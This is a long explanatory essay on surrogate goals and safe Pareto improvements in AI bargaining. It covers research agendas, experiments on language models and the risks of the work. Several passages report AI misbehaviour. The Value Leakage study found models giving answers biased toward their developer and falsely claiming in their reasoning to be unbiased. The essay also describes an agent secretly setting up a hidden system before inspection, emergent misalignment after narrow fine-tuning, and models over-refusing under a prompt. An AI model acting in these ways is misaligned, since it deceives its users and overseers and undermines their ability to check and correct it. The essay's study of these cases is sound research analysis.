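Theoretical work has also identified a reason for refusing SPIs that skill alone may not overcome. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises a 2026 post on three reasons why SPIs might not be in each agent's own interest. The previous sections covered two of them, higher demands and disagreement over which SPI to use. The third is that an agent may opt out to signal that it is aggressive. Kovarik had earlier described a similar problem in repeated dealings, where an agent might turn down an SPI that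 would benefit it in the hope of getting a better one next time.

Suppose accepting an SPI would leave an AI 2 units better off in the present dispute, but refusing would make its rival think it is tougher and concede 1 extra unit in each of the next five disputes. Refusing gains the AI 5 units and forgoes 2, so it comes out 3 ahead and has reason to refuse even if it fully understands the SPI. The post also describes when agents can prevent each obstacle, so signalling need not rule out SPIs altogether, but it shows that a highly capable AI could still not use one.

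### CLR's plans for 2027

In November 2026, DiGiovanni published CLR's plans for its 2027 work on SPIs. The plans keep the reasoning of the April agenda but split its aim into two. CLR would like the transformative AIs it can influence to implement SPIs, and the agents those AIs bargain with to be willing to take part. Implementation lock-out threatens the first aim, and incentive lock-out threatens the second.

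The second aim is harder for any one developer to achieve. A developer can write an exception into its own AI's rules, but it cannot choose the goals or commitments of a rival's AI. It can still avoid giving the rival a reason to refuse, for example by not making its own AI more aggressive in the expectation that conflict will be mild.

According to the plans, both kinds of lock-out become more likely if the leading AI companies pay little attention to SPIs and if AIs do not become especially good at reasoning about them. An AI might learn to negotiate, write contracts and make binding commitments long before it can tell which commitments are unwise. The work is most useful during that gap. If AIs acquire both skills at the same time, the default-adoption objection is close to correct.

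Center on Long-Term Risk says it will keep asking experts for feedback on the plans and would not be surprised if its priorities changed.

### Solving the foundations first

Another view accepts that surrogate goals are valuable but holds that people who want AIs to use SPIs should mainly solve the foundational problems of decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and of game theory, which studies how agents should act when their results depend on one another. On this view, AIs built on good foundations would use SPIs, or something better, however well people understood them, and adding SPIs by hand would be hopeless if the foundations remained faulty. Oesterheld described this view in his exchange with Kovarik and expressed some sympathy for it, although he had spent a lot of time on the formal theory of SPIs.

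The view also draws on Kovarik's objection. If SPIs work fully only when people act as though nobody had thought of them, believing in SPIs should not much change what people do, so studying them formally would have little practical value.

Oesterheld thought this argument had enough gaps to make formal work worthwhile. In particular, using SPIs effectively might depend on subtle features of an agent's design that people would overlook if they did not understand SPIs well. The timing of surrogate goals is a good candidate for such a feature. Two AIs could have the same decision theory and surrogate goal, but only one could benefit if the other's principal had fixed its demands before giving it the goal, and a correct decision theory would not undo that commitment.

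Kovarik first wrote that AIs could use methods like SPIs only if people formalised them. A reader objected that if people can start using such methods without a formal theory, AIs could too. Kovarik agreed and instead made the weaker claim that formal work makes it more likely that AIs will use them successfully.

It is also uncertain whether AIs would correct bad foundations by themselves. DiGiovanni cites Cooper and others, who argue that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. An AI that is bad at chess can learn from the games it loses, but an AI with a questionable decision theory judges its choices by that same theory, so it may see nothing to correct. Future AIs' incentives to use SPIs could therefore depend on the attitudes that earlier AIs or people happened to have. This is a reason to work on foundations, but also a reason to doubt that capable AIs will reach the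 right answer from any starting point.

The foundational work may itself be risky. In the same discussion, another participant warned that learning more about game theory before making certain commitments could put an agent at a disadvantage, much as Bob could be worse off if he reads Alice's commitment before making his own.

Neither field needs all the researchers. If 20 people worked on foundations and none on SPIs, moving one to SPIs would reduce the foundational effort by 5%, and that person might find a design mistake that the other 19 would miss. If the two fields had equal numbers, it would be much harder to decide whether to move someone.

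### Whether the research can wait for better AIs

Even if someone needs to do the research, AIs may soon be able to do it far more cheaply. CLR is preparing for this in its third workstream. It intends to leave AIs some questions that seem important but less urgent or harder to make progress on, such as how an AI's attitudes to decision theory affect its reasons for using SPIs.

In April, DiGiovanni reported that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, although they helped with some tasks. This was an informal impression of models from early 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. DiGiovanni also thought the range of tasks models could help with might soon grow quickly. It would be unwise to plan for 2027 as if the April assessment still holds.

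The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is building a benchmark to track what models can do. Its agenda proposes asking models to find places in a long document where the writer has confused two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", to separate serious objections from superficially plausible ones, and to find and repair errors in theoretical claims. Some tasks would require models to reproduce results that CLR has not published, so they could not recall the answers. CLR plans to keep the benchmark private for now, because companies could use it to train models in general conceptual reasoning, which has other uses. In its summer update, CLR said the benchmark was still under construction and a staff shortage was holding back the whole agenda.

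DiGiovanni expects two main obstacles to handing the research over to AIs: knowing which tasks CLR can trust them to do when nobody can check the answers quickly, and giving them suitable data and tools. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about renegotiation follows from its assumptions, but not that real AIs will hold the beliefs the theorem assumes.

*Value Leakage* (2026), a study by Jan Betley, Johannes Treutlein and others, shows how answers of this kind can go wrong. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose that the choice of company had influenced its answer. When asked for rough numerical estimates in another task, Claude models falsely claimed in their reasoning to be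 unbiased, while Qwen models explained how their values affected their answers.

The study did not test reasoning about SPIs. But an AI advising on a bargain between its developer and a rival could be biased in the same way, and its advice would be just as hard to check.

DiGiovanni is less worried about deliberate sabotage, because SPIs benefit all parties and a misaligned AI has no clear reason to obstruct them. This argument is more convincing for SPIs in general than for the details of a particular SPI, because an AI with its own goals could sincerely support SPIs and still steer researchers towards a version that favours it.

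Waiting may still be sensible for much of the theory. Suppose a question that takes a researcher one year now would take a tenth of that in two years, with AI help. The same amount of work would then answer ten questions instead of one, so waiting is better unless the answers would lose more than 90% of their value in the meantime.

That could happen with a question about lock-out. If a developer will settle its rules on changing values next year, an answer that arrives a year later will be of little use to it, however little work the answer took. By contrast, a proof that extends the renegotiation theorem to a new class of games would probably be almost as useful if it came later. CLR would also find it hard to postpone its plan to record examples of good and bad AI reasoning as it works, because later AIs would need those examples before they could take over the research.

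## What developers, principals and AI systems could each do

The developer that trains a model, the principal who deploys it and the AI itself could each implement a surrogate goal. They control different decisions and have different ways of convincing a threatener that the change is real.

### Developers

A developer could train a model to respond to surrogate threats as it responds to ordinary ones. Every copy would then have this disposition, so a threatener who learned of it once would know what to expect from every business and person using the model. A mistake in the training would also affect every copy.

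The developer would need many pairs of matching threats to train on. It would also need to know which bargaining decisions to postpone until the surrogate goal is in place, and researchers have not settled this. Its incentive to do this work is fairly weak, because it would pay for the training and take the blame for any odd behaviour, while most of the benefit would go to the principals whose agents receive threats. Some customers might also prefer a model that never gives in to threats.

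Publishing a rule would be easier. Many developers publish a specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. As an example of a partial commitment, DiGiovanni gives strong norms of impartiality in bargaining, written into a specification that others can audit. A developer could add a policy on threats, such as requiring a model to take a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat to spend the same sum on hurting its user. Rivals could read the rule, but they would still have to check that the model follows it and that the developer will not drop it later.

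This kind of openness has some precedent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, credits Anthropic with publishing its model specifications and its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. It also notes that Anthropic commits to third-party audits in its safety framework. Auditors could in principle also test how a model responds to threats.

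A rule on surrogate goals would probably be new to these documents. In its summer update, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) names no company that has adopted one, but the update mainly covers CLR's own work, so it is weak evidence about what companies have written on threats in general.

A developer could also simply keep the option open, for example by adding an exception to a ban on value changes. It doesn't have to convince threateners of anything at that stage, because the model's behaviour stays the same. It only needs to know which of its rules could interfere with adopting a surrogate goal later.

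### What a principal can do with a language model

Most principals can't retrain a leading model from scratch, but they can instruct it, build software around it and sometimes pay for further training on their own examples. Oesterheld and colleagues tested all three approaches in their April 2026 study, using burned money as the surrogate.

GPT-4 drafted the 101 scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, who owns a restaurant, to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A successful method would make the agent give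 in to the surrogate threat as often as it gives in to the ordinary one, without making it more likely to give in to the pointless threat.

The team compared four methods:

1. A single prompt explains surrogate goals, tells the model to adopt one and gives examples of what does and does not count as a surrogate threat.
2. Software runs the three-step method described earlier, with separate prompts to detect, translate and answer a surrogate threat.
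3. The same software uses a model with extra training for the translation step.
4. Further training, known as fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the models were already old when the results appeared. Every model received standard instructions to ignore silly threats and give in to highly effective ones, so how often the models gave in shows little about how they would behave without those instructions. The useful comparison is between a model's responses before and after it received the surrogate goal.

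For each scenario, the team estimated how often the original model gave in to the ordinary threat and how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat. It squared the differences and averaged them over all scenarios. With only 20 answers per scenario, chance has a large effect on this average. Two batches of 20 answers from a model that gives in half the time would have an average squared difference of 0.025, which looks like a real gap of 16 percentage points. The team subtracted the expected noise, so some of its estimates are slightly below zero.

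Two methods came close to the original responses, and fine-tuning did slightly better than the three-step method. The ranking was the same for every model. After correction, a squared difference of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about 3 percentage points. The three-step result for GPT-3.5 is less reliable than the others because the model refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

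The ranking changes when side effects are included. The team wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody made a threat but the agent could stop money from burning, for example when a bush fire approached a house full of cash. An agent with a good surrogate goal should act in these scenarios as it did before it had the goal. The last column gives the approximate change in how likely the agent was to prevent the burning.

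| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Three steps | Nearly the best | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points when combined with the single prompt |

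The three-step method has few side effects because it passes any input without a surrogate threat to the model unchanged. Neither this method nor fine-tuning measurably changed how models responded to ordinary threats. Neither made models noticeably more willing to give in to pointless threats, whereas the single prompt had inconsistent effects.

The team also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The three-step method and fine-tuning changed the scores very little or not at all. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of the capability tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall with that prompt, but it refused far more often when the team asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality.

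Overall, the results favour the three-step method. Developers who would rather train the disposition into a model may do better to use that model's own answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from GPT-4, the stronger model. This was so even though the team had discarded some of GPT-4's answers so that both sets had the same share of answers in which the model gave in.

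Newer models may follow a single prompt better than these did. But more capable models are more likely to notice that refusing a surrogate threat hurts nobody, which is a reason to keep the final decision in a separate context.

### What the study does not test

The experiment supplied the threat in each scenario and measured only the target's response. It therefore gives no evidence that real threateners would switch from threats of rumours to threats of burning money, and the whole benefit of a surrogate goal depends on that switch. The experiment also didn't require convincing anyone that the agent had the goal.

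In the experiment, the agents could also only give in or refuse. Outside it, Bob's agent might respond to negative advertisements by running positive ones, but it has no obvious equivalent response when Alice threatens to burn money. An ordinary threat may also draw in a third party that a surrogate threat would not. In such cases, it is unclear what it would mean to respond to both threats in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat.

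### Making a principal's promise binding

The three-step software solves Bob's technical problem, but Alice has no reason to trust it if Bob can switch it off. When she threatens to burn money, Bob loses 5 if his agent concedes and nothing if it refuses, so he gains 5 by overruling the agent.

Bob could let Alice test the agent by sending it matching ordinary and surrogate threats. If the agent conceded to 60% of ordinary threats but only 50% of surrogate ones, she would need nearly 400 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, she would learn only how the agent behaved during the test.

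The principal could also deposit more than 5 units with someone both sides trust and agree to forfeit it if he interferes. This works like the contract that pays a lawyer according to the modified game. The agent's own refusals must not count as interference, so the holder needs records showing who made each decision.

If both principals are willing to cooperate, they can make binding agreements about their actions instead of changing what an agent wants. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments to the games with slips of paper described earlier. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. Each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player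 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, because swerving always gives a higher payoff.

Complete concession still helps, because 8 units are more than the 6 the players can otherwise share. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and commit to what each combination will lead to. If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays 3 units in compensation, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a lottery gives a five in twelve chance of the crash and otherwise has both swerve, for an average of −2 each. Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons as before to choose "dare" or "swerve", and neither ends up worse off.

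Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can also make new SPIs possible by committing to destroy some of their own gains. In another version, the players sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on what they write. An SPI of this kind exists in almost any game in which one side's gain is not always exactly the other's loss. In randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments, produced SPIs more often than earlier methods did, and the SPIs were more valuable.

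Like other joint SPIs, these agreements are easier to check than an AI's goals, but both sides have to sign them. So they won't work if Alice would refuse to negotiate with Bob, and probably won't work if her threat is illegal.

### AI systems and their successors

An AI that expects threats against its own goals has a stronger incentive than a developer to adopt a surrogate goal, because it would bear the loss itself. It could modify its own goals to include one or build a successor that has one from the start. DiGiovanni lists both as commitments that advanced AIs might be able to make, and also lists interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings and could help others verify such commitments.

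Handing over all later decisions to a successor at once, including what to demand, helps credibility. A rival then only has to check that the successor has the surrogate goal and that nobody can overrule it, though DiGiovanni leaves open whether this would be enough.

An AI under human oversight may not be allowed to hand over its decisions in this way. Its overseers want to be able to correct it, retrain it or shut it down, and doing any of these could undo the surrogate goal. They might do so with good intentions, because giving up a market so that a rival won't burn its own money looks like a malfunction to someone reviewing the agent's decisions.

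Overseers could approve the arrangement in advance and agree not to intervene once a dispute has begun, while keeping the power to change how the agent handles later ones. This would give Alice some protection against a sudden reversal. But the overseers would have to accept a bad deal if the agent made an ordinary mistake, and they might reasonably refuse when the stakes are high. Overseers who distrust the agent more can also do less to help it make a believable commitment.

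Verifying an AI's goals may also be difficult for other AIs. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses the older expectation that advanced AIs would have elegant designs and could read one another's source code. Systems produced by large-scale training may instead be as opaque as human brains. AIs trained in different ways may even understand one another less well than people do, because they lack people's shared evolutionary history.

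Leskelä suggests that early AIs could be poor at making commitments but highly capable in other ways, and that later ones might redesign themselves to be more transparent. If so, people or earlier AIs may settle important parts of how AIs bargain before AIs can adopt believable surrogate goals. A redesign would also leave a loophole, since an AI could secretly change something in its surroundings before letting others inspect it. For instance, Bob's agent could set up a second system to resist Alice and then show her that its own goals are acceptable.

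One possible remedy is an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than the AIs it examines, built only to judge whether they intend to keep their commitments. Several AIs could build it together and watch one another so that none of them biased it, or AI companies could set one up in advance. Leskelä warns that it might take more resources than the agreements it makes possible would justify. Even a large advantage in intelligence might not be enough to judge the AIs' intentions, since people still mostly don't understand the 302 neurons of a tiny worm.

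AIs could also rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, A and C can use B to confirm an agreement. This would require fewer resources than a central arbitrator. But B would need to judge how C would respond to surrogate threats, and a good record in ordinary trade may not be strong evidence of that.

### What the threatener has to do

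The threatener decides what to threaten, regardless of who adopts the surrogate goal. It will target the surrogate only if it knows about the surrogate, believes that the agent cares about it and is able to threaten it.

ScamCo would probably never read a restaurant's policy on burned money. David's agent could mention the policy when the first threat arrives, but by then ScamCo may already have paid someone to prepare the rumours. ScamCo could more easily learn about a rule that applied to every copy of a widely used model. In a dispute between two powerful AIs, each would probably study the other closely enough to learn about such a policy.

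Making the threatener believe in the surrogate goal is harder, and a discount can only partly make up for doubt. DiGiovanni notes that a target can make the surrogate threat cheaper to compensate the threatener for the risk that the target won't respond as promised. In the example of Bob and Alice, Alice can make only one threat and always carries it out if the agent refuses. If the agent has the surrogate goal, it treats both threats alike. If Bob is lying or will overrule the agent, the threat of burning never works. The table uses their payoffs to show how sure Alice must be of the surrogate goal before she prefers to threaten burning.

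| Alice's cost of burning the money | If the agent concedes to 90% of ordinary threats | If it concedes to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| 1 | 98.1% | 83.3% |
| 0 | 95.6% | 60% |

The advertisements cost Alice 2 units, so the small discount used earlier is enough only if she is almost certain. Making the burning cheaper helps, but if the agent usually concedes, even a free surrogate threat would not tempt her when she is only 95% sure, because she would risk a concession worth 5 to save a cost she rarely pays. Letting Bob overrule the agent in one case out of ten has the same effect as a 10% doubt.

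Agents that refuse more often are easier to protect, because Alice has less to lose by trying the surrogate. They also benefit more from a surrogate goal.

A threatener who can burn money may not be able to carry out an ordinary threat, and vice versa. An AI with no money cannot threaten to burn any, even if it could do serious damage in another way. A stranger with no means of hurting Bob could still burn $100. The translation prompt in the April 2026 study instructs the model to replace the burning with "a more intuitive threat" of the same cost. If the stranger had no real threat available, the model might invent one and concede to it. A practical version would first have to check whether the threatener could have carried out an ordinary threat.

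### Where research could change behaviour soonest

The table compares the parties. The judgements about incentives are rough, and they could change if threats against AI agents become common.

| Party | What it could do | What others must be able to check | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the disposition, publish a rule or keep the option open | The model follows the rule and the rule will last | Weak, except for very cheap measures |
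| Principal | Add software, post a deposit or sign a joint agreement | Nobody will switch off or overrule the agent | Moderate if it expects threats |
| AI | Modify itself or build a successor | It has the new goal and has handed over its later decisions | Strong if its overseers allow it |
| Threatener | Aim at the surrogate | It could have carried out an ordinary threat | Small, and only if it believes the target |

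Principals are technically able to act first. They could install the three-step software without a developer's permission, and it adds only one extra request to the model for an ordinary message. But few businesses have a reason to install it yet, and protecting them from ScamCo would do little to prevent catastrophic threats between powerful AIs.

Research is more likely to have an important early effect by influencing the rules developers set for their models. Only a few companies write these rules, the rules can carry over from one model to the next, and an exception that keeps surrogate goals possible has little downside.

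Researchers should find out whether threateners respond to the disposition before asking a company to train it. They could extend the April 2026 study by letting a second agent choose between an ordinary threat and a surrogate one, then varying the discount, the evidence that the target has the goal and the principal's power to overrule it. If the second agent kept choosing the ordinary threat even with good evidence and a generous discount, training the target better would not solve the problem.

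## How the work could do harm

The work does net harm at the central values of the expected-value model if b, the harm it adds, is above 0.216. Harder bargaining is the most discussed of several sources of this harm.

### Agents that guard their surrogates

If a surrogate goal makes an agent really mind an event, the agent has a reason to prevent that event even when nobody is making threats. Kovarik imagines an agent that fears water guns as much as real guns and campaigns to ban water guns. Spending resources this way would make the agent less competitive, which could put principals who adopt surrogate goals at a disadvantage.

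Baumann suggests keeping the surrogate goal dormant until someone makes a threat. The agent would then object to a platinum sphere only if someone created it to carry out a threat, so it would have no reason to watch the platinum market. But it would have to tell threats apart from ordinary offers of trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. A small amount of guarding against such spheres could be useful, since observers would see that the agent cares about the surrogate goal.

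The agent might also protect its surrogate with another surrogate. Once Bob's agent minds burned money, it has the same reason to deflect threats to burn money that Bob had to deflect the advertisements. Each new surrogate would have to be slightly cheaper to threaten than the last. If each one cut Alice's cost by 5%, ten would reduce it from 2 units to about 1.2, and she would then profit from threats if the agent refused less than 81% of the time, up from 71%. If she lost track of the current surrogate, she might go back to the advertisements.

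To prevent stacking, Baumann proposes that the agent commit to its new goals, but he warns against simply making further changes impossible, because there may be undiscovered good reasons to change the goals again. Blocking all further changes could therefore cause implementation lock-out. Agents that follow updateless decision theory might avoid the problem. They choose the best overall policy in advance, so they could take surrogate threats seriously without changing what they want. It is uncertain whether advanced AIs will reason this way.

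### A worst outcome that anyone could cause

Yudkowsky's version attaches an enormous penalty to a string of characters that a prankster could easily write on a piece of paper. Suppose an AI counts the string as a loss of a million units and puts the chance that someone writes it this year at 1 in 100,000. Its expected loss is 10 units, as much as Bob would lose from the advertisements. To eliminate the risk, the AI might sacrifice nearly 10 units of what its principal wants.

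A surrogate is safer if violating it takes about as many resources as causing the original harm. Baumann also recommends a surrogate that can be violated to any degree, such as a sphere, where larger spheres are worse. A threatener who wants to make a worse threat can then threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding the original goal to the threat. Burning money works this way too, because a prankster who wants to upset Bob's agent a lot has to burn a lot of money.

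A badly chosen surrogate could make threats more effective. If Alice feared for her life and chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate, a death threat would threaten both goals at once. Baumann also describes a more ambitious variant in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something wonderful, so that carrying out a threat does good. Unless that goal stayed dormant when no one was threatening the agent, the agent would work against the wonderful outcome. Baumann considers this variant particularly brittle.

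### Help for extortionists and cartels

Surrogate goals could make extortion less risky for the extortionist. Much of what discourages extortion today is the risk of being taken to court, damaging one's reputation or having third parties side with the victim, and a threat to do something harmless might carry none of these risks. For example, threatening to kill someone is a crime, but threatening to make a platinum sphere, which an AI has the surrogate goal of preventing, probably is not.

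Suppose Alice expects to lose 6 units to lawsuits and bad publicity if she threatens the advertisements. Even if Bob's agent is certain to concede, she gains only 5, so she is better off leaving him alone. If she can threaten to burn money without that loss, she comes out 5 ahead. The surrogate goal then causes a threat she would not otherwise have made.

The agent could compensate for the missing legal penalty by conceding less readily to surrogate threats, but it would have to estimate the penalty for each threatener. Courts could also treat surrogate threats as extortion. Neither remedy would help much between powerful AIs that no court can punish, though such AIs have fewer legal penalties to escape.

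The problem is harder when many agents adopt surrogates. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives also want her to live. If she and four relatives would each give up 2 units to save her, a threat to her life is worth 10 units to the threatener. If each of the five has a different surrogate, a threat against any one surrogate is worth only 2, so the threatener goes back to threatening her life. If they share a surrogate, a threat against it is also worth 10, but anyone else who adopts it becomes exposed to threats that would otherwise not have affected them.

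Baumann's solution is to assign surrogates so that similar goals remain equally similar. All the agents would have to coordinate on this, and some might prefer a rarer surrogate that attracts fewer threats. A developer that trained every copy of a model to care about burned money would face a version of the problem, since a single threat to burn a $100 note could target thousands of businesses at once. The developer could limit each copy's concern to money burned as a threat against its own principal.

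SPIs can also hurt outsiders, because the guarantee covers only the parties to the bargain. Suppose a price war would cost each of two firms 10 units and save their customers 30. If the firms agreed to simulate the price war instead of fighting it, together they would be 20 units better off and their customers would be 30 worse off. Competition law may forbid this, but regulators could find it hard to detect if the firms' AIs made the arrangement by reading each other's code. Surrogate goals are less suited to collusion than simulated conflict is, since firms usually cut prices to win customers rather than to hurt a rival. But two AIs with surrogate goals could still settle a dispute at the expense of people outside the bargain.

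### Side effects of training

Training a model to have a surrogate goal could change more than its response to threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk has contributed to research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In the original experiments, Jan Betley and others trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice. In some cases, up to half of the responses were misaligned.

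Training on harmless data can also cause misalignment. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on expressions of unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other things, and it then gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the questions from the original experiments. A strong aversion to platinum spheres is also an odd preference, so training a model to have it might carry a similar risk. But Woodruff's comparisons traced the effect to the tastes being unpopular, so a merely unusual preference may be safer.

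Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for the code for a computer security class. Training examples that explained why an agent minds burned money might similarly make the model less likely to associate the behaviour with malice. Oesterheld and colleagues found few side effects when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on surrogate threats, but the insecure-code effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. Researchers could test for emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a newer model on surrogate threats and asking it the questions from the insecure-code experiments.

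A malicious AI might want to cause suffering for its own sake. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes malicious personas as an especially concerning failure from an s-risk perspective. It also mentions unpublished work on whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. Anyone who wanted to teach SPIs through thousands of simulated disputes would need to rule out a similar effect.

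### Commitments that come too early

A developer or an AI that hurries to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment might settle on a faulty version.

The exploitable fallback that Finnveden found in the set-based renegotiation algorithm shows how this work could do harm. An AI that had irrevocably bound itself to the published version could not adopt a corrected one, and its rivals could learn from the paper how to exploit it. A clause allowing corrections would reduce this danger, but it would also give threateners a reason to doubt that the policy will last.

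Promoting surrogate goals can also weaken other agents' reasons to take part. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports progress in understanding when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them. Such efforts could, for example, prompt principals to commit to tough demands in advance. Not everyone who reads about surrogate goals would use them well. Keeping new work private would offer limited protection because the basic idea has been public since 2017.

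### Whether anyone can tell if the work helps

These harms have partial remedies, but nobody has the data to estimate b reliably. Philosophers call people clueless about a choice when they cannot say that either option is better or that the two are equally good. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) argue that people who judge actions by all their consequences, including those in the far future, are often clueless in this sense. Three of the paper's four authors, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé, also proved the 2025 theorems on renegotiation.

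Their main example adapts a case from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor chooses between a charity that provides malaria nets and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 units to one child, and the wish is worth 1 to another. The future is worth −100 if people deplete the world's resources and 50 if they don't. The chance of depletion is 30% if the donor funds the wish. If the donor funds the nets, the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, because saving lives may affect population growth.

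The wish has a total expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. The nets have a value of 15 if the chance of depletion is 30%, but −60 if it is 80%. Kollin and colleagues think that choosing a single probability in such cases would be arbitrary. They use the whole range and call one option better only if it does at least as well as the other at every probability in the range and better at some, so neither charity counts as better than the other.

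The case for surrogate goals can have the same structure. With the other factors at their central values, the benefit is 0.216 if b is 0 and −0.284 if b is 0.5. Someone who confidently puts b at 0.1 should favour the work, while someone who cannot rule out any value of b from 0 to 0.5 is clueless about it. Higher stakes do not resolve this cluelessness if the side effects grow in proportion. If E and b are both ten times as large, the benefit ranges from 2.16 to −2.84.

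The work may also have consequences that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people who care equally about everyone cannot trust their intuitive comparisons of strategies to account for such consequences precisely enough.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill don't think this kind of uncertainty defeats the case for trying to improve the far future. They doubt that any reasonable range of beliefs includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues reply that this is too confident. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a bioweapon. Drawing attention to catastrophic risks could also give bad actors ideas, and this concern applies directly to research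 on the worst threats an AI could make.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Most people would still choose the nets, because they clearly do more good for the two children. Kollin and colleagues try to justify this choice by "bracketing" the effects the donor is clueless about. In the bottom-up version, the donor sets aside each beneficiary for whom it is unclear which option is better and adds up the effects on everyone else. This excludes effects on the future and leaves 10 against 1 in favour of the nets.

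The bottom-up version can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. The table shows how much options A and B would benefit each of three people, depending on whether some event happens. The chance of the event could be anything from 0 to 100%.

| Option | If the event happens | If it does not | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

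B is better overall whatever happens, but it is unclear which option is better for the second person or for the third. Bottom-up bracketing ignores both of them and selects A, which gives the first person 1 unit. The result also depends on how one divides the beneficiaries. If the second and third people counted as one beneficiary, B would clearly be better for that beneficiary and the method would select B.

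Kollin and colleagues prefer a top-down version, which uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. In the table that group is all three people, so the method selects B. In the charity case it is the two children, so the method selects the nets. If there are several such groups and their comparisons favour different options, the method gives no ranking.

Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A below B, B below C and C below A. Someone who followed such a ranking naively could make a series of trades and end up with something strictly worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues extend the method to sequences of choices in a way that avoids this, but they are not sure their extension is the best one.

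They conclude that bracketing favours "neartermism", a focus on the more immediate effects of actions. Near-term causes also have uncertain side effects, but *what to do about near term cluelessness in animal welfare* points out that feedback and the track records of similar projects can make people relatively confident about some of them.

### What bracketing implies for surrogate goals

For a donor who accepts bracketing and is clueless about b, surrogate goals would probably rank below malaria nets. Nearly all the hoped-for benefit goes to possible victims of future AI conflict, whom the donor would set aside. The remaining benefits, such as protecting a few businesses from extortion, are small. This would be true even if the donor's best guess was that the work had a high expected value.

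Kollin and colleagues set effects aside because their direction is unclear, not because they are distant. A conflict five years away would therefore change the argument only if its nearness made the effects of the work easier to judge.

Bracketing gives much less guidance to a donor choosing between surrogate goals and another project on AI conflict. If the donor is clueless about the long-term effects of both, setting those effects aside leaves little to compare. The paper is therefore mainly an argument against the whole field, and the argument depends on the donor being unable to narrow the range of b. A donor willing to use a single best estimate can reject the argument.

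The argument is also weaker against cheap experiments than against promotion. Kollin and colleagues suspect that their method may fail to recommend gathering information even when that seems clearly worthwhile. If a test showed that b was almost certainly below 0.1, the donor would no longer be clueless about the work and would have no reason to set its effects aside.

### The demand for robustness

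CLR has responded by looking for interventions whose value does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025), DiGiovanni set out two tests and credited the framework to Leskelä. An intervention is outcome-robust if changing its target in the intended direction would do good. It is implementation-robust if it would change the target in that direction without doing enough damage elsewhere to outweigh the benefit.

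An intervention can increase the risk it targets, or reduce that risk while increasing another. For example, AI safety work might make companies complacent and so raise the risk of an AI takeover. Or it might lower that risk but make a war between great powers more likely.

SPIs do fairly well on the first test, though outsiders such as the firms' customers may end up worse off. Most of the dangers described above concern the second test. Training could change a model's character, publicity could encourage tougher demands, and an early commitment could preserve a mistake.

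This helps explain why CLR asks developers only to keep the option open. Suppose a broad campaign has a d of 0.02, the central value, and a b anywhere from 0 to 0.5. A narrow exception to a ban on value changes might have a d of 0.005 and a b between 0 and 0.01. The campaign's benefit then ranges from −0.284 to 0.216, and the exception's from 0.044 to 0.054. The exception's maximum benefit is a quarter of the campaign's, but its benefit is positive across the whole range.

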